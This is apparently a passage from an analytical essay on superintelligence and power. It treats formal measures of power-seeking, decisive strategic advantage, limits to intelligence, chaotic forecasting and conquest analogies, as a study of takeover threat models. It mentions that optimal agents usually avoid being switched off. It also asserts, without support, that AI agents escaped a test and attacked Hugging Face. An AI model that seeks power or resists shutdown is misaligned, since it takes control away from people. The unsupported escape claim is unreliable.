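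The calculation is easy if the agent chooses one lasting outcome and each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. With one possible outcome, the agent gets 1/2 on average. With two, it can pick the better reward, which averages 2/3. With n outcomes, the average is n/(n + 1).

The sealed system cannot change anything outside, so we can treat it as having one outcome and a power of 1/2. Suppose the grid's switch settings lead to five outcomes that matter. A perfect agent controlling the grid would have a power of 5/6, but our program is far from perfect.

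Turner and colleagues illustrate this problem with a lottery. Some ticket will win, and a perfect agent would choose it, but it seems wrong to say that an ordinary buyer has the power to win. Their second version therefore replaces the perfect agent's actions with the best ones the real agent knows. If the grid program knows how to bring about only three of the five outcomes, its power is 3/4.

| Agent | Outcomes within reach | Outcomes it knows how to reach | Power |
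|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant system, sealed | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Grid controller that acts at random | 5 | None reliably | 1/2 |
| Simple grid program | 5 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Brilliant system in control of the grid | 5 | 5 | 5/6 |

In this example, access matters more than intelligence. Connecting the brilliant system to the grid raises its power from 1/2 to 5/6, while replacing the simple program with the brilliant system raises power only from 3/4 to 5/6. This result depends on the numbers chosen. If the simple program could run the grid in only one way, it would be no more powerful than the sealed system.

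The measure ranks the systems sensibly, but it cannot show that one agent is a trillion times more powerful than another. An agent with a trillion outcomes to choose from would have a power just below 1, less than twice that of the sealed system. Even the ratio of 5/6 to 1/2, about 1.7, has no fixed meaning, because adding 1 to every reward lowers it to 1.2 without changing any agent's best action.

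The choice of goals can even reverse a power ranking. If the only goal we count is for a machine to be off, a machine that is already off has the maximum power. Turner and colleagues reply with a proof that holds for any set of goals. If one state offers all the options of another and some more, and we swap the rewards among the outcomes in every possible way, the state with more options has at least as much power in at least half of the cases. This is a good defence of the ranking, but it does not provide a natural scale for differences in power.

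### Enough to beat everyone else

Power also depends on opponents. A chess player with a hundred good moves may still lose to someone who has found a better one. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage relative to opponents, as a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. An agent with such a lead could use it to become a singleton, though it need not.

No fixed multiple of human ability guarantees a decisive strategic advantage. Even a system a billion times more capable than people would lack one if it had an equally capable rival, and a system only slightly better than the best human organisations might have one if nobody noticed it in time or could defend against it.

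The size of a lead in capability depends partly on how fast everyone is improving. Suppose two projects improve at the same rate and one is six months ahead. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every week, the leader is 26 doublings ahead, a factor of about 67 million. For this reason, Bostrom thought a single project was more likely to get a decisive advantage if progress from human level to superintelligence was very fast.

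Even a large factor would not settle the matter, because defending can be much easier than attacking. A country with a few nuclear submarines can deter a far richer one from invading. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it never tried to dominate the world, so historians can still argue about whether it could have.

### From intelligence to power

Many people who worry about superintelligence think that it would become extremely powerful even if it started with little access to the world. Their argument has roughly four premises:

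1. A superintelligence could find plans and inventions that no person or organisation could.
2. It would have enough access to the world to carry them out, or could get it.
3. Better plans would make a large difference, because time, materials and chance would not hold them back too much.
4. Rivals could not match it or stop it in time.

If all four are true, a superintelligence could gain very great power, though it would not necessarily try to. Turner and colleagues prove that, in many simplified worlds, keeping options open is best for most goals, and this usually includes not being switched off. But gaining power can also delay an agent in reaching its goal, and in one of their examples, the move that leads to greater power is the best choice for only a third of goals. Their proofs also assume perfect agents that can observe everything, and they say that their results do not prove that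 a superintelligence would seek power.

The premise about plans follows almost directly from the definition of superintelligence, wherever better plans exist. The premise about access is less certain, as the sealed system shows. But nobody would pay for a system whose output no one reads, and once people act on its advice, it can affect the world through them. Sealing can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test and attacked Hugging Face.

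*The industrial explosion*, an EA Forum post, describes how AI could increase physical production without robots. In the first phase, AI directs human workers and makes them at least as productive as today's best workers. This requires only cognitive ability from the AI, so it could begin before fully automatic factories exist, but its speed would depend on regulation and how quickly people adapt. Workers can also refuse instructions, so a system that relied on them would have less secure power than one that controlled machines directly.

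### What could hold better plans back

Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and list six kinds of limit:

- **Physics**: besides the speed of light and Landauer's limit, there is a maximum speed of computation, and a maximum amount of information that a given space and energy can hold.
- **Real time**: if a system cannot simulate an experiment precisely enough, it has to wait for the real one.
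- **Physical manipulation**: building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter may be impossible to make.
- **Ignorance**: nobody can observe everything, and every measurement has a finite precision.
- **Complexity**: some problems need an impractical amount of computing, though good approximations are often much easier to find.
- **Logic**: no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop.

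These limits are real, but we can learn little from them about how powerful a superintelligence would be. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell from the list whether one could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate.

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, approaches the question as an economist might. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, observes that more pilots are of little help to an air force that has run out of planes. He proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, summarises the five factors that he thinks limit those returns:

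- experiments take real time
- some problems need data that nobody has yet
- some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict
- people may resist changes, or have to remain involved
- physical laws set hard limits

Most of these are also in Genewein and colleagues' list. The main addition is people, and Amodei may underestimate how much they matter. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) argues that human imperfections and institutional and legal constraints limit progress more than he believes, so it will be slower than he expects.

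Amodei notes that intelligence can loosen some of these constraints in the long run. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test. Instant design would save only two years. But if nine out of ten drugs fail their tests, a system that chose better candidates could save much more. Raising the success rate to one in two would reduce the average number of drugs tested to find one that works from ten to two, though each test would still take eight years. A system that found a reliable early sign of whether a drug works could shorten the tests themselves.

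A commenter in LessWrong's *Dario Amodei machines of loving grace* asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of the bottlenecks to progress. This is a fair objection to any confident prediction that progress will be slow. But being unable to rule out a shortcut is not evidence that one exists, and for some problems there are good mathematical reasons to expect more intelligence to help very little.

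### A trillion times better at forecasting the weather

Weather is chaotic, which means that small errors in a forecast's starting measurements grow. If they double at a fixed rate, a forecast remains useful for

doubling time × log2(largest acceptable error / starting error)

Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.1 degrees, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches five degrees. The forecast would be useful for about 11 days. If a superintelligence measured the atmosphere a trillion times more accurately, the error would need about 40 more doublings to reach five degrees, because 2^40 is about a trillion. This would add 80 days, so the forecast would be useful for about three months, only about eight times as long.

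The real gain would probably be much smaller. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features of the weather, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones and then spread to the large ones. If observing features half as large extended a forecast by three days, and each further halving added only 63% as much as the last, the gains would be 3, 1.9, 1.2 days and so on. They would never total more than about eight days, however fine the measurements. The numbers are illustrative, but in any case like this, intelligence cannot make up for the missing information.

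A superintelligence could still limit the harm from weather it could not predict. For example, it could design houses that withstand any likely storm without knowing when the next one will come. Chaos would be a more serious obstacle to plans that depend on a long chain of exact events, such as a scheme to win an election by influencing one conversation years earlier. A system could reduce this problem by watching what happened and adjusting its plan, if it still had enough access to intervene.

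### Small advantages in conflict

One side can defeat another despite limits on what anyone can achieve, because both face the same limits. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* argues that relatively small advantages in science, technology and strategy have repeatedly allowed some groups to dominate others. Its example is the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. It adds that small advantages can compound quickly, and that an AI's advantages would probably be large.

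The point about compounding is sound if the stronger side can reinvest its gains. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 5%, the first will be about ten times as large as the second after 50 years. An AI system that could improve itself or build factories quickly might create such a gap much sooner, but only if its rivals could not copy its methods.

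The conquistadors are a less straightforward example. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with only a few hundred Spaniards, but tens of thousands of local allies later fought alongside them, and smallpox killed a large part of the population. The allies fit the argument fairly well, because a clever AI might also recruit people who had their own reasons to help it. The epidemic does not fit it, because the Spaniards did not plan the outbreak or understand its cause. A fair test would also include invaders who lost despite having better technology, such as the Norse, who had iron weapons but abandoned their Newfoundland settlement about a thousand years ago.

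The Spanish conquest shows that one group can dominate another without being more intelligent. This adds to the worry that a superintelligence might need only a modest lead to dominate, but it also means that we could not predict the winner of a conflict from how many times more intelligent one side was.
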